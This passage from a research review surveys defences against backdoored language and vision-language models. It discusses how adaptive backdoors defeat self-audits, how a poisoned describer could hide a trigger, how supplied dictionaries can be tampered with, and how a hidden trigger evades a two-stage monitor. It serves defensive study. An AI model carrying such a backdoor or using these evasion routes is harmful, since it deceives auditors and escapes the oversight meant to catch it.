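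Detection worked very well against ordinary backdoors on most of the five classification tasks. In the adaptive test on news topics with Qwen2.5-7B, the average AUROC across four kinds of trigger fell from 0.914 to 0.467, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A second audit asks the model to quote its evidence, then checks whether it gives the same label to the quotations alone and to separate parts of the text. This raised the average to 0.648. If the auditor accepts a 10% false positive rate on clean inputs, between 46% and 63% of triggered inputs still pass the audit and produce the attacker's label. Accepting a 20% rate only reduces this to between 43% and 51%.

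Liu and Zou attribute the remaining failures partly to using the compromised model to check itself. A genuine quotation can support a label without being the reason for it. They recommend using an independent verifier against attackers who anticipate the audit, though this costs more and they did not test one.

### Detectors for image-and-text models

Neither Ge and colleagues' detector nor a newer one in *HalluProbe* (2026) has been tested against attackers who adapt to it. HalluProbe looks for a word that a poisoned model tends to hallucinate when describing unrelated pictures. It runs the model on each picture with and without heavy noise. At its standard setting, it doubles each word's score from the noisy version and subtracts the score from the original. Suppose "skier" scores 9 on the original and 6 on the noisy version, while "dog" scores 3 and 5. The combined scores are 3 for "skier"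 and 7 for "dog", so the model uses "dog" instead of "skier" in its description. HalluProbe flags a model if one hallucinated word is much more common than the next most common one across 100 clean pictures.

On three vision-language models and six attacks, it caught 405 of 432 poisoned models and wrongly flagged about 7% of clean ones. Neural Cleanse, an inversion method adapted here to the same models, caught 215 and wrongly flagged about 17% of clean ones. This comparison fills part of a gap in the evidence from Section 2. Neural Cleanse caught 70 of the 72 models with a simple patch trigger, but only 145 of the 360 with other triggers. Inversion can therefore perform poorly on generative models even when the attacker isn't trying to evade it.

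HalluProbe's leading word reveals an attack's target but not its trigger. All six attacks in the main test replaced "person" with "dog". Five other pairs gave similar results, but they were also simple replacements. *HalluProbe* discusses attacks that leave the training labels correct but does not test the detector on them. *Phantasia* (2026) reports a backdoor that evaded current defences for vision-language models and still worked.

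For contrastive models, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, developed CLIPGuard, which covers one square of a picture at a time and measures

$$\Delta_i=\lVert e_i-e_0\rVert_2,$$

the distance between the vector $e_i$ with square $i$ covered and the original vector $e_0$. It then examines objects in the most sensitive squares and repaints those that seem responsible for the caption.

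On one set of small photographs, CLIPGuard cut the average success rate of four traditional attacks from 98.4% to 3.2%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 90.0% to 84.0%. The success rate of BadCLIP, a sophisticated attack, fell from 98.2% to 3.3% on the same photographs. The highest success rate left after repainting was 6.2%, for a trigger blended over the whole picture. But BadCLIP wasn't designed to escape CLIPGuard, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test an attacker who knew their method. An auditor could see a real trigger in the region CLIPGuard identifies, but only after receiving a picture that contains the trigger.

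### Where steering-based description is exposed

No published study has tested steering-based description against an adaptive attacker, so the weaknesses below are inferred from other methods.

The trigger might have no feature of its own. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from activations, and the hidden backdoor that Keenan and colleagues tested made several activation-based detectors unreliable. The detector that still worked, with an AUROC of 0.910, used more of the activations than a single feature captures. Even when the attacker isn't trying to evade detection, clean-label backdoors rely heavily on features whose descriptions would probably look ordinary (Section 4).

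The description might also be correct but sound harmless. If the trigger is a coffee mug, steering may produce "a white mug on a table", and an auditor reading thousands of descriptions would have no reason to investigate it. A common trigger is risky for the attacker, however, because users will set it off by accident and might notice. If one user picture in 1,000 contains a mug and the model processes 100,000 pictures a day, a backdoor that works 90% of the time will go off about 90 times a day.

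The auditor could test every description, however harmless it sounds. Inserting each of 5,000 described concepts into 200 pictures and querying both the suspect model and a clean reference model requires two million answers, or about 54 hours of computation under the assumptions in Section 5. But to wrongly flag no more than 5% of clean models, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless concept in 100,000. Random variation is manageable if the backdoor is strong, but natural triggers could still cause many false alarms. Noise patches would probably escape this test too (Section 5).

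The most direct weakness is that the attacker may have poisoned the language model that writes the descriptions. It could describe a steered trigger feature as something else, or give the same answer as it does for a blank image. Liu and Zou's results make this plausible, because their poisoned classifiers produced explanations that looked better grounded than those for clean inputs in most of the tests. But a text classifier's explanation differs from a description of a steered visual feature, which an attacker might find harder to control without knowing the auditor's dictionary, layer and prompt.

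### Checking the auditor's own tools

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can tamper with a supplied dictionary with little change in several standard quality measures. Trained activation readers can also miss information. In one test in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, a reader trained on the original model recovered a hidden word 94% of the time, but readers trained on the suspect model recovered it only 35% of the time.

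An auditor should therefore train these tools independently of the model's supplier, or at least verify them. Training a dictionary for one layer of Gemma 3 took about six hours on one GPU (Section 3), so it may be affordable. It is safer to train an activation reader on data from the original model than on data from the suspect model. The choice is harder for a dictionary, because one trained only on a clean model may lack directions that the poisoning created. If the budget allows, the auditor could train one dictionary on each model.

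The auditor could test a tool by planting several known backdoors in a clean copy of the model and checking whether the tool finds them. The planted triggers should include faint patterns and ordinary objects as well as conspicuous patches. If the tool uses a downloaded dictionary, the auditor should also compare the model's answers with and without it, because a dictionary can score well on reconstruction and still change the model's behaviour.

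### Independent describers and combined methods

Using an independent model to describe the features would remove the suspect language model's control over the wording. This is easiest when the attacker fine-tuned a public model and left its vision encoder frozen, because the original language model can then read the encoder's output without further training. Its descriptions won't reveal the backdoor, since the attacker changed neither the encoder nor the original language model, but they give each feature a name that the attacker can't alter. The auditor can then compare the two models' answers and test the named concept in pictures, as in Section 5.

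If the attacker changed the encoder, the original language model may misread its output. Training a new describer would help, but the describer could still report the encoder's target instead of the trigger (Section 3).

Combining methods should make evasion harder if the methods depend on different evidence. A backdoor would have to leave little trace in the weights, have no recognisable feature and resist inversion while still working. But the experiments above don't show how much harder evasion becomes. Khilar's most successful attacker escaped one method with no measurable drawback, and none of the four papers tested an attacker who had to escape two different kinds of audit at once.

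The rule for combining methods also matters. Suppose two methods each flag 7% of clean models, and their errors are independent. Counting a flag from either method as a detection gives a false positive rate of about 13.5%. Requiring both to flag the model cuts this to about 0.5%, but an attacker then needs to defeat only one method.

Keenan and colleagues propose a compromise for monitoring inputs, in which a fast activation check passes suspicious cases to their slower method. Their own hidden backdoor could defeat this arrangement, since a triggered input that the first check classifies as normal never reaches the second. Also sending a random sample of the apparently normal inputs to the slower method would give the defender some chance of catching such a backdoor, though a trigger used only once or twice would probably still go undetected.
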